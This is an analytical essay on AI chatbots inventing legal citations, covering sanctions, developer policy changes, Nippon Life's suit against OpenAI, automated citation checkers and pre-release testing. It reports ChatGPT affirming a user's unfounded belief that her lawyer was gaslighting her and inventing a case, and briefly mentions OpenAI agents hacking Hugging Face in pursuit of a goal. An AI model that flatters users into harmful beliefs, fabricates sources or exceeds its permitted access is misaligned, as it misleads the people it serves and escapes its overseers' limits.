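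Judges have concluded that mild penalties don't work. Sugar quotes the *Fivehouse* court's call for "more punitive sanctions" to deter others and the Fifth Circuit's remark that the problem "shows no sign of abating". But judges write sanctions orders only about lawyers whom earlier penalties failed to deter, so the orders don't show how many others were deterred.

Cases of repeat offending have the same limitation as evidence. In a New York case described in Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026), a judge penalized a plaintiff and its lawyer, referred the lawyer for discipline and restricted further filings. The plaintiff then filed a flurry of motions, nearly all with signs of AI fabrication. This case and those of Feldman and Raja Rajan show that penalties and warnings sometimes fail. Measuring how often they fail would require following every lawyer a court has sanctioned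 and counting how many reoffend.

Rising counts don't show whether sanctions deter lawyers either, because more lawyers now use AI. The share using it rose from 30% in 2024 to 62% in 2026, according to a State Bar of Texas survey reported by KSAT. If sanctions had made each user 40% less likely to cite a fake case in a filing, the number of lawyers doing so would still have grown by 24% (62 ÷ 30 × 0.6 = 1.24). Sanctions can also raise the count, because an award like MacMull's pays lawyers to look for their opponents' errors.

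A falling count would not show that sanctions deter lawyers, either. Henderson reports that Charlotin found fewer cases worldwide in 2026 and credits both greater awareness and better models. More than half of the cases on his list in October were from 2026, so the yearly total did not fall. He may have meant the decline from one quarter to the next. Even if the decline is real, sanctions are only one possible source of the awareness, and better models could reduce errors among lawyers who still don't check their citations.

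Larger fines alone may also do little to deter lawyers. Suppose an unchecked brief has a 10% chance of containing a fake case, half of those lead to a ruling, and 27% of the rulings carry a $5,000 fine. The expected fine is 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.27 × $5,000, or about $68. Looking up 20 citations at a minute each costs a lawyer who bills $300 an hour about $100. With these invented numbers, checking costs more than the expected fine, though a public order with the lawyer's name on it may hurt far more. Tripling the fine would make checking worthwhile for a lawyer who weighs the risk, but it would not affect one who, like Malaty, does not believe that a chatbot can invent a complete citation, or one who does not know that a colleague used AI.

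Nobody seems to have published a study comparing courts or periods to see whether sanctions or new rules reduce fake citations. Adam Feldman's study explains how courts choose penalties, not whether the penalties work. Florida would be a good place to test the local orders, because several of its judicial circuits had them before June 2026. Researchers could randomly sample briefs filed before and after the orders began, in circuits with and without one, and look up every citation. Circuits may have adopted orders because they already had more fake citations, so comparing the changes in their rates would be fairer than comparing the final rates. If the share of briefs with a fake case fell from 2% to 1% in circuits with an order and from 2% to 1.5% elsewhere, the order would account for about half a percentage point of the drop.

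To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result with an effect that small, a study would need about 20,000 briefs per group in each period. Checking that many is feasible only with an automated lookup like Free Law Project's. If the orders had cut the rate by one percentage point while it stayed at 2% elsewhere, about 5,400 briefs per group in each period would be enough.

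## What have AI developers and legal research vendors changed?

Courts can punish whoever files an invented case, but developers have more control over whether one appears in the draft. Since *Mata*, OpenAI and Anthropic have changed how they train their models, added a search or warning to their products, and revised their terms of use, mostly without referring to court cases. Several of these changes followed well-publicized sanctions, but the sanctions did not necessarily cause them. Before Castel fined the lawyers in *Mata*, OpenAI was already training GPT-4 on false answers that users had flagged.

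### Models and products

When Anthropic released Claude 2.1 in November 2023, it reported that the model made half as many false statements as Claude 2.0 on a set of difficult factual questions. This was partly because the new model was much more likely to respond that it did not know. Anthropic's example question was about the population of Bolivian cities rather than law.

OpenAI made a similar claim when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. It wrote that, with web search on, GPT-5's answers to typical ChatGPT questions were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's. Like OpenAI's figures for GPT-4, this compares two models and is not an error rate. It is also weak evidence about case law, which makes up a small part of what people ask ChatGPT. On case law, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 invented or mismatched citations about five times as often as the best GPT-4o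 model. Both results can be right, since a model can improve on the average question and get worse at one kind of task.

Search is the more promising change for invented cases because it gives readers a source to open. OpenAI added web search with linked sources to ChatGPT in October 2024, and promoted it for news, sports scores and stock prices. In January 2025, Anthropic released Citations, a feature that lets companies building on Claude have it cite the exact sentences in a document that support its answer. Anthropic reported that Citations improved recall by up to 15% over most customer-built systems. It named Thomson Reuters as an early user, which makes this the closest of these changes to legal work. Citations should make a misrepresented authority easier to catch, since the reader sees the passage, but someone must first supply the right decision.

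A notice under ChatGPT's chat box also warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and advises them to check important information. Like OpenAI's November 2022 warning, it does not mention that ChatGPT may invent sources.

### What the legal vendors now promise

The legal publishers had made much stronger claims than the chatbot developers, but they weakened those claims after Magesh and colleagues tested their products in 2024. LexisNexis narrowed its promise of hallucination-free citations to cover only the links, which customers can check by clicking.

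Thomson Reuters, which had talked of "nearly zero" hallucinations, responded to the study in May 2024. It said that Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was about 90% accurate in internal tests on the kinds of questions customers ask, and that it had told customers the product could be wrong. At that rate, a lawyer who asks 20 questions while preparing a brief should expect about two inaccurate answers. Magesh and colleagues had measured 42% accuracy. Their harder questions probably account for some of the gap, but outsiders would need the company's test questions to work out how much.

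### Anthropic's lawyers and Claude

In 2025 an error by Claude embarrassed its developer, Anthropic. Concord and other music publishers were suing the company in federal court in California over its use of song lyrics to train Claude. Olivia Chen, an Anthropic data scientist, filed an expert witness statement that cited an article in the journal The American Statistician. In May the publishers' lawyer told the court that no such article existed.

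Ivana Dukanovic, of Anthropic's law firm Latham & Watkins, explained two days later that the article was real. The firm had found it through an ordinary search and asked Claude only to format the citation. Claude gave the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors, and the firm's manual check missed the mistake. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen struck the paragraph of Chen's statement that relied on the article.

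This case shows that a chatbot can introduce an error into a citation even when the source is real and the lawyers have already found it. They had given Claude only a clerical task. The link led to a genuine article on the right subject, so a reader would have noticed the error only by comparing the article's title and authors with those in the citation. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to tidy a list of citations therefore has to check the list again afterwards, even if every entry was correct before.

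### OpenAI's rule on legal advice

OpenAI also changed its terms. Its *Usage policies* (2025) barred the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. This wording took effect on 29 October 2025, though a saved copy of the page shows that OpenAI had posted it by 3 October. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* dates the change to October 2024, but OpenAI's list of revisions has no entry between 10 January 2024 and 29 January 2025.

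OpenAI had already restricted legal advice before it revised its usage policies in 2025. An earlier version, copied in DAO AI's *Usage policies*, prohibits "engaging in the unauthorized practice of law, or offering tailored legal advice" without review by a qualified person. The 2025 revision applied a single set of rules to all of OpenAI's products.

Some news reports made the 2025 rule sound broader than it was. The Japan News' *Nippon Life Insurance's U.S. Arm Sues OpenAI Over Legal Assistance* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also prohibited using ChatGPT to draft court documents, but the policy does not mention drafting. It was also unclear whether the rule covered someone asking about her own lawsuit. She is arguably using ChatGPT for the "provision" of legal advice if it answers her, but she is not providing advice to anyone.

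OpenAI has since made this much clearer. Its *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, instead bars "building or offering AI tools" that give other people the kind of tailored advice reserved for licensed professionals, unless one is appropriately involved. People who ask about their own cases do not break this rule. OpenAI's summary of the revision, dated 21 October, does not mention the new wording. The wording probably arrived with that revision, because ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to company policies, had found no substantive change to the page as of late July.

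In the same revision, OpenAI widened a separate rule on human review. The rule had prohibited automating "high-stakes decisions" in areas such as law without human review, and it now also covers "submissions" that materially affect a person's rights. An AI agent that filed a brief nobody had read would seem to break this rule. OpenAI doesn't mention invented cases or tell users to look up citations in either the 2025 or the 2026 version.

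These rules affect who is responsible for an answer more than what the answer says. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a law firm's note to clients about the 2025 revision, says people could still ask OpenAI's models for legal advice and the revision was essentially an attempt to limit liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* says Google and Anthropic use disclaimers for the same purpose. It quotes the lawyer Brenda Leong, who thinks people bear some responsibility for understanding that the machine is "definitely not your lawyer".

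### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, a subsidiary of the Japanese insurer, sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026. The court now has to decide whether a developer can be liable for legal help that its chatbot gave. The account below is based on the allegations in the insurer's complaint (Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, 2026).

Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance from Nippon through her employer, and claimed benefits in 2019 for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. Nippon stopped paying in November 2021, and she sued. They settled in January 2024, with Dela Torre giving up all claims connected with the policy in return for a payment. The court dismissed the case "with prejudice", meaning she could not bring it again.

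A year later she told her lawyer she wanted to reopen the case, and he said that was impossible. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT answered that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case, which the judge denied on 13 February 2025 because "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". The day before the ruling, she had filed a second lawsuit, against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon to it.

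Reports differ on how much Dela Torre filed. Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire* gives numbers for the first lawsuit only, while Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, counts more than 60 filings and a subpoena across both. According to the complaint, she followed her motion to reopen the first case with 21 more motions, a subpoena, and eight notices and statements, which makes 31 filings. In the second lawsuit, Nippon lists 44 motions and similar papers and 14 requests for judicial notice, which ask a judge to accept a fact without proof. One document appears on both lists, so the second lawsuit had 57 filings. The total is 88, not counting the complaints that opened and amended the second lawsuit. Nippon alleges that ChatGPT drafted or helped draft all of these filings.

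The insurer makes three claims:

- **Tortious interference with a contract.** OpenAI knew of the settlement, because Dela Torre had described it to ChatGPT, and induced her to break it.
- **Abuse of process.** Dela Torre used the courts to take revenge on Nippon, and OpenAI aided her.
- **Unlicensed practice of law.** ChatGPT researched, advised and drafted for her in Illinois without a license.

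Nippon wants $10 million in punitive damages and $300,000 in compensation, roughly what it claims to have spent on the litigation. It also wants the court to prohibit OpenAI from helping Dela Torre with legal matters and from practicing law in Illinois.

### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI first said that the complaint "lacks any merit whatsoever", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI for practising law*. In May 2026 it asked the judge to dismiss the case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney* (2026) quotes OpenAI's main argument, that ChatGPT is "not a 'person,' but a tool" that uses statistics to predict words. On this view, the first two claims fail because a tool cannot know about a settlement or intend that someone break it. OpenAI added that ChatGPT helps people access the courts, and that Nippon's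 "apparent frustration with having to defend a pro se lawsuit" was no reason to hold it liable, as RTÉ reported.

Nippon replied that it was suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a manufacturer is responsible for its tools. It argued that the way OpenAI trained the model showed the necessary intent, and that the company knew of Dela Torre's chats because it monitored users. Nippon later cited OpenAI's report on how its AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI had called those agents "hyperfocused" on their goal, a description Nippon considers inconsistent with a model that merely predicts words.

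OpenAI can praise ChatGPT's legal help and deny that it can give legal advice without contradicting itself, although Kalish accuses the company of inconsistency. A book of legal forms can also be very useful to someone without a lawyer, and it has no intent. Nippon's difficulty is showing that OpenAI knew what a user had typed. Interference with a contract requires knowledge of the contract, and automated monitoring of millions of conversations does not mean that anyone at OpenAI had heard of this settlement.

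The licensing claim depends less on anyone's state of mind. Kalish points out that a friend who gave Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law, since Illinois exempts people who represent themselves but not those who assist them. He also notes that Nippon relies on a nineteenth-century statute about unlicensed persons rather than a 1917 statute that bars corporations from providing legal services, which would seem to fit OpenAI better. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

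OpenAI's new rule took effect more than nine months after Dela Torre started using ChatGPT for her case. If it had taken effect in October 2024, three months before she started, she might have been breaking it. Nippon uses the delay as evidence that OpenAI tolerated legal use. But Nippon goes too far in alleging that the earlier terms did not restrict legal advice, given the version of those terms that DAO AI copied.

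### If every citation had been real

Nippon identifies only one invented case in all these filings. In an April 2025 request for judicial notice, Dela Torre cited Carr v. Gateway, Inc., 944 F. Supp. 2d 602, but the cited page belongs to a case about unpaid overtime. When Nippon asked ChatGPT about Carr, it produced the same false citation and a summary of the supposed decision.

Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* calls the citation "garbled", which may be more accurate than Nippon's statement that the case exists only in Dela Torre's papers and in ChatGPT. The Illinois Supreme Court decided a real Carr v. Gateway in 2011. That case also concerned an arbitration clause, and it appears in volume 944 of a different series. Like the Zicherman citation in *Mata*, this one seems to combine a real name with an invented court, year and holding.

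Correcting the fabricated citation would have saved Nippon very little. If the $300,000 were spread evenly over the 88 filings, the one with the invented case would account for about $3,400, and Nippon would still have had to answer the rest of that document. The main expense came from litigating a dispute it had already paid to end, against an opponent who could produce a new motion in minutes. The judge also refused to reopen the first case for reasons other than a false citation.

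That motion also shows that legal help can go badly wrong without an invented source. ChatGPT based part of it on Rule 60(b)(3), a real federal rule that lets a judge undo a judgment because of fraud or misconduct by an opposing party. But Dela Torre's complaint was that her own lawyer had pressured her into signing. Anyone who looked up the rule would have found it, and would have had to read it closely to see that it did not fit. The alleged harm began earlier, when ChatGPT endorsed her suspicion of a lawyer whose advice was broadly correct.

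Stanford Law School's post also concludes that the failure was in ChatGPT's design, not hallucination. It argues that OpenAI should be liable for making a defective product, because it could have built ChatGPT to refuse to give tailored legal conclusions. This argument avoids the question of whether a program can practice law or intend anything. But a firm refusal would also cut off people with good claims and no lawyer, and the post concedes that Dela Torre had turned to the only legal resource she could access. A more limited change might have prevented much of the cost. ChatGPT could have explained that a dismissal with prejudice is very hard to undo and that the settlement had released her claims, while still helping her find another lawyer to review it.

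### Can software catch the errors?

Fabricated citations should be easier to deal with than bad advice, because a program can check a finished draft whichever model wrote it. To test such programs, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022 and planted errors in half, ranging from nonexistent cases to altered quotations. They added the 300 answers from *Large Legal Fictions* that they had checked by hand. The programs could search the web and CourtListener.

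The researchers reported recall, the share of actual errors that the system finds, and precision, the share of flagged passages that are errors. A system can score perfectly on one measure and poorly on the other, for example by flagging everything (perfect recall) or only a single obvious fake (perfect precision).

| System | Recall | Precision | Errors found per 100 | False alarms along the way |
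|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.4% | 40.8% | 84 | About 122 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% | 63 | About 20 |

The researchers gave the same kind of task to Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. They ran GPT-5 in their own system, so they were comparing two complete systems rather than the models alone. Without search, GPT-5's recall was only 58.2%.

Which system is better depends on who uses it. A lawyer checking citations before filing benefits from GPT-5's higher recall, because a missed fake can harm a lawyer far more than a false alarm that takes a minute to dismiss. A court using a checker to decide whom to question would have more reason to prefer Claude Code. Neither could replace reading the cases, since GPT-5 missed about one error in six and Claude Code missed more than one in three.

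False alarms would probably be a greater burden in real use. About a quarter of the citations in the researchers' collection contained an error. If only 10 in 1,000 were wrong, and each system kept flagging correct citations about as often as it did in the test, GPT-5 would find about 8 of the 10 errors but raise roughly 400 false alarms. Claude Code would find 6 and raise about 60. These estimates are rough because a system can flag one citation more than once, but they show why a lawyer might soon stop reading the warnings.

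Some of the failures come from the systems themselves. GPT-5 was limited to 30 steps per excerpt, and running out of steps caused more than a third of the misses the researchers examined. It often repeated searches that had already failed. The excerpts typically contained two citations, while the longest brief in the researchers' collection had more than 1,000.

The other main problem is access to the decisions, which better models will not solve. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not match to a case. GPT-5 flagged 25% of them as hallucinations, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66%, apparently treating a gap in the collection as proof that the case was fake. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the others through other searches and left 33 unresolved. Even when the systems retrieved a decision, about a fifth of the copies had no usable text or no page numbers, because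 the standard page numbers come from commercial publishers' editions.

American judicial opinions are in the public domain, but no free service holds them all. The federal courts' system charges by the page, and Liu and colleagues cite commercial searches that cost up to $100 each. CourtListener also does not show whether a later court has overruled a decision. Liu and colleagues conclude that reliable checkers will need either wider public access to case law or a commercial database. Westlaw and Lexis already have such databases, but a checker limited to their subscribers would not reach most people who represent themselves.

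## Could the harm have been measured without a public release?

Since before ChatGPT, OpenAI has argued that some dangers of a language model become visible only when people use it. It releases successive models to the public partly to learn from their use, an approach it calls iterative deployment. If the argument holds for invented citations, finding out required some of the damage in court. That damage is much harder to justify if a study without a public release could have produced the same knowledge.

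### The argument for release

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), published eight months before ChatGPT, says that two years of offering GPT-3 to outside developers gave the company "insights we couldn't have gained without the experience of real-world deployment". Its best examples concern misuse. The company had prepared mainly for threats such as political disinformation, then found people using the model for spam about dubious medical products and for racist role-play. It had also capped the model's output length because people behind earlier propaganda campaigns had written long articles, but a pilot study suggested that the cap did little to stop people breaking the rules.

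OpenAI made these discoveries under much tighter control than it later had over ChatGPT. GPT-3 began as a private beta, and OpenAI reviewed how developers used it and had only recently ended the waiting list. The post recommends learning "at small scale" before a larger launch. Its evidence therefore supports testing with real users, which a company can do without opening a product to everyone.

OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) came out on 5 April, five weeks after LoDuca filed the Mata brief and seven weeks before Schwartz named ChatGPT as the source of the fake cases. OpenAI wrote that it could not predict every way people would use or abuse its technology, so "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". It also argued that society needs time to adjust to AI, and that people contribute more to the debate once they have tried it.

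The point about unpredictable uses is weaker for invented citations, because OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* had already warned of convincing but subtly false text and of users who trust it too much. A developer that can describe a failure this precisely can usually design a test for it.

By March 2025, OpenAI had turned the argument into a general principle. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* says that if AI improves gradually, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The post contrasts this with the company's more cautious treatment of GPT-2, a 2019 model that it at first held back. Brundage, who had since left the company, disputed that history. Fortune's *OpenAI ex policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI* (2025) reports him saying that GPT-2's launch was fully consistent with iterative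 deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. If he is right, a developer can learn from use without a sudden launch to everyone.

OpenAI still defends the principle, with more conditions. In April, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that society has to "contend with each successive level of AI capability", which takes time, but that this was not the company's only safety strategy. In September, shortly before the Astra model launched, The Tribune's *Balancing capabilities and safeguards crucial for next-gen AI models, says Sam Altman* quoted him saying the world needs to understand "how models perform in the real world".

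The latest statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, is dated 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's launch. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI now proposes that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. But these thresholds concern superintelligence and whether people can still monitor a model, so they would not have prevented the release of a chatbot that invents court cases.

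### Who pays for the lesson?

People who join a drug trial agree to take a risk. ChatGPT's users arguably did too when they signed up, but Avianca's lawyers and Judge Castel never agreed to anything. Liu and colleagues point out that when filers don't verify their citations, opposing lawyers, clerks and judges have to do it, and they cite several courts that disapprove of this. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of public defenders' views on AI, quotes a judge who complained of the "excessive time" that fake citations had taken. That lost time burdens taxpayers and other litigants, "many of whom wait years for a resolution".

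Williams describes a "misallocation" in which the people least able to evaluate AI become responsible for doing so. Guidance in New York calls for legal aid programs to track their own error rates, and at least one judge there improvised reliability experiments while deciding a dispute. Williams is criticizing court rules and guidelines, not OpenAI's decision to launch, but the complaint extends to the launch because legal aid programs would have had much less to test if developers had first published error rates for legal work.

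Defenders of release can answer that delay also harms people who never agreed to it. Someone with a good claim and no lawyer goes without help for as long as the developer keeps testing. This is a serious reason to accept some harm to third parties, but it doesn't excuse failing to track that harm. In 2022 OpenAI said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year. But the widely quoted count of fake citations comes from Charlotin, not from a developer.

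### Cheaper ways to learn the same things

People have learned several things about invented citations from the public use of chatbots, and some were much easier to find out in advance than others.

| What people learned | Cheapest study | Possible before launch? | What the study would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models invent cases | Ask for authorities on a few dozen legal questions and look them up | Yes | Whether anyone would rely on them |
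| How often they do so in law | Have the model draft documents like those in court records and check every citation | Yes | The requests people would really make, and changes in later models |
| Whether users check | Give lawyers the model, a brief to write and a deadline | Yes | Habits that form over months, and pressure from real clients |
| How many filings are affected | Look up every citation in a random sample of briefs | No, only a forecast | Real cases cited for things they do not say |
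| Which groups are hit | Repeat the drafting test with people who have no lawyer | Partly | People who go to court only because a chatbot makes it easier |
| How institutions react | Ask judges and court officials to respond to a mock filing | Partly | What they do after hundreds of real ones, and how long it takes |

The studies in the first two rows would have taken very little work. One librarian, spending a minute on each, could look up 100 citations in under two hours. If 25 were fake, the true rate would probably be between 17% and 34%, with a somewhat wider range if the errors came from only a few documents. That estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to justify telling lawyers not to trust the citations.

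Liu and colleagues needed only 92 prompts, but they based them on filings that had already gone wrong, and no such filings existed before launch. A developer could have used ordinary briefs instead, but might have missed requests to support a position that no court has ever taken. Outside researchers would have needed the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and Magesh and colleagues struggled to get access even to a product already on sale.

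The number of affected filings is a better argument for release, because it is zero before launch and forecasting it depends on how many lawyers will adopt the product, which nobody knew in November 2022. Even after release, someone has to sample the filings and look up the citations to estimate the number.

Judges shown a mock filing with invented cases would probably have predicted sanctions, since Rule 11 already covered such citations. They would have been less likely to predict how much judges' responses would differ. By October 2025, American judges had issued more than 100 orders on AI, ranging from outright bans to disclosure requirements, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*

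### A trial with lawyers before launch

Before release, a developer could have run a trial to learn whether users check the citations, the most important question it could have answered in advance. Researchers have since run similar trials. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, timed them, and graded the work without knowing who had used it. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

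A second trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two newer tools: Vincent AI, which searches legal sources, and o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that 127 students completed six assignments and that both tools substantially improved the work on four of them. According to the trial's registered plan, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry et al., 2024), the assignments were typical of a junior associate's work, and students were randomly assigned one tool or none for each.

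This trial also looked at hallucinations in the students' work. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate with Vincent AI was about the same as with no AI, while o1-preview introduced new hallucinations. Minnesota Law's *Can Artificial Intelligence Be Trusted to Get the Work Done?* says Vincent AI reduced hallucinations. The two accounts agree if Minnesota Law was comparing Vincent AI with o1-preview. Either way, researchers can measure which errors survive into finished work. But the participants were students, and the researchers registered their plan in December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch. The method didn't require a public release, since a developer could have given participants an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement.

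Suppose a developer recruits 300 practicing litigators before launch and gives the model to 200 of them, chosen at random. Everyone has four hours to write a brief and can look up cases on a free site such as CourtListener. Half of each group has to argue a point that courts have already rejected, as Schwartz did. The software records every citation the model produces, and staff look up every citation in the final briefs. At $300 an hour, the lawyers' time would cost $360,000, compared with the roughly $300,000 that Nippon claims to have spent responding to a single ChatGPT user.

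The main result is the share of final briefs that cite a nonexistent case among lawyers with the model, compared with the share among the 100 lawyers without it. The software's record also shows how many fake citations the lawyers caught. If the model puts three in every draft, or 600 in total, and 90 remain in the final briefs, the lawyers caught 85%.

It also matters how the remaining 90 fakes are distributed. If they are all in 30 briefs, three in each, then 15% of the lawyers caught none, and the true share of affected briefs is probably between 11% and 21%. If every lawyer had a 15% chance of missing each fake, about 77 briefs would contain at least one. The first pattern would suggest a careless minority, while the second would mean that lawyers who do check still miss fakes, which is a stronger reason to build an automatic lookup into the product before launch.

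This score does not count what a brief leaves out. Williams calls a missed controlling decision an error of omission and notes that nothing in the text shows it is missing. To measure omissions, an expert would have to list, before the trial began, the authorities that a good brief should cite.

### Would the volunteers behave normally?

Lawyers who know researchers are watching may check more than they do at work. They also have some reason to expect mistakes, because they have agreed to test an AI product, and the most careless or overworked lawyers are unlikely to volunteer. A moderate change in checking can greatly affect the result. If each draft contains three fake citations and lawyers have a 90% chance of catching each one, 27% of the final briefs will contain at least one. If the chance falls to 60% when nobody is watching, 78% will.

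Lawyers in a study could also check less carefully than usual, because a fake case in a mock brief can't lead to a fine or lose a client's lawsuit. Researchers could get some idea of how much being watched matters by telling a random half of the lawyers that someone will look up every citation. If that half leaves far fewer fakes, checking depends heavily on the expectation of being caught, and the other half may still have checked more carefully than lawyers do in ordinary practice. The researchers could also tell participants that the study is about drafting speed and reveal its real purpose afterwards, if an ethics board approved the deception.

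A second stage could test what lawyers do after someone objects, the point at which Castel found that Schwartz had acted in bad faith. A few days after the lawyers hand in their briefs, a mock opponent would write to each lawyer who cited a fake case, saying that the case can't be found. The researchers would then record who looks up the case, who withdraws the citation and who defends it. Volunteers with no reputation at stake would probably find it easier to admit a mistake than Schwartz did.

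Even a well-run trial could not rule out a rare failure. If none of the 200 briefs written with the model contained an invented case, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, if lawyers used the model for a million briefs, 15,000 would contain an invented case. The result would also apply only to the version tested, and Williams notes that a model's performance can change even when its name stays the same.

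### Releasing the model to a few firms first

A limited release would avoid some of these problems, and it fits OpenAI's account of iterative deployment. OpenAI has said that it may restrict models with unacceptable risks to "constrained environments" or trusted users. A developer could have given ChatGPT to 100 law firms and a few courts for six months, on the condition that they label every document they drafted with it, report every invented case that anyone found, and let an auditor look up the citations in a random sample.

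This would have covered work done for real clients under real deadlines. It would also have shown how many filings lawyers had prepared with the model, a denominator that is still unknown after four years of public use. The audit is essential because firms can report only the errors they notice and have good reason to keep quiet about them. Williams complains that lawyers' private pilots are not recorded or shared, so the developer would also have had to agree to publish the results.

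The choice of firms could easily have made the model look too safe. Large firms with librarians and good databases would have been the easiest to recruit, but most of the firms in Pfefferkorn's sample were small, so the release would have needed to include many lawyers who practice alone. Opponents would still have had to deal with any fake citations that got through, but with a label on each filing, they would at least have known to check.

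The biggest gap would have been people without lawyers, who account for most of the American cases on Charlotin's list. They have no firm to enroll them or report their errors. A developer could have reached some of them through court help centers, but if staff corrected the papers before filing, they would have removed the errors the study was meant to find. If staff did not correct them, the developer would knowingly have let vulnerable people file unreliable documents. A small release also could not have shown whether easy access to a chatbot brings more people to court. If AI caused the rise in self-represented cases after ChatGPT's launch, it did so because anyone could use it.

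Competition is another difficulty, because a lawyer who could not get one company's model might have used another's. A cautious developer could have lost customers without preventing many fake citations. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI now makes a related argument for shared standards, saying they would protect more cautious companies from a competitive disadvantage.

### Did visible harm change anything?

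Supporters of release can fairly reply to all these proposals that some effects appear only when millions of people use a product, and that institutions respond to harm they can see. A passage on overreliance in a developer's technical document was unlikely to change how judges run their courts. Castel's ruling got far more attention from judges, and other courts have cited it hundreds of times.

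Events after that ruling only partly support the reply. Charlotin's list was still growing in 2026, years after the danger became public. Liu and colleagues describe a common expectation that better models and well-publicized sanctions would make the problem temporary, but conclude that it is "not yet self-correcting". The growth does not prove that publicity was useless, since there might have been more cases without Mata.

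Still, courts were slow to turn the lesson into rules. Florida's rules took effect three years after Castel imposed his fine, and in October 2026 Demir still described the Texas and State Bar of California rules as proposals. Anyone who defends release as a way of learning has to weigh the harm done during those years against what was learned.

Visible harm also led institutions to write rules more readily than to measure the problem. In New York, Williams found that official documents called for error rates and independent tests that did not exist, and prescribed training, checklists and human review instead. Four years of public use had not produced the figures that a trial like the one above could have provided before launch.

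Courts sometimes act on measurements. Williams gives the example of technology-assisted review, in which software searches a large set of documents for those relevant to a lawsuit. Researchers compared the software's choices with samples that people had labeled, and courts have accepted the method on that basis for more than a decade. That task is easier to evaluate than a brief, because the set of documents is fixed and a small error rate is acceptable. But it is just as easy to check a record to see whether a cited case exists, so developers and courts could have measured at least that part of a chatbot's legal work in a similar way.
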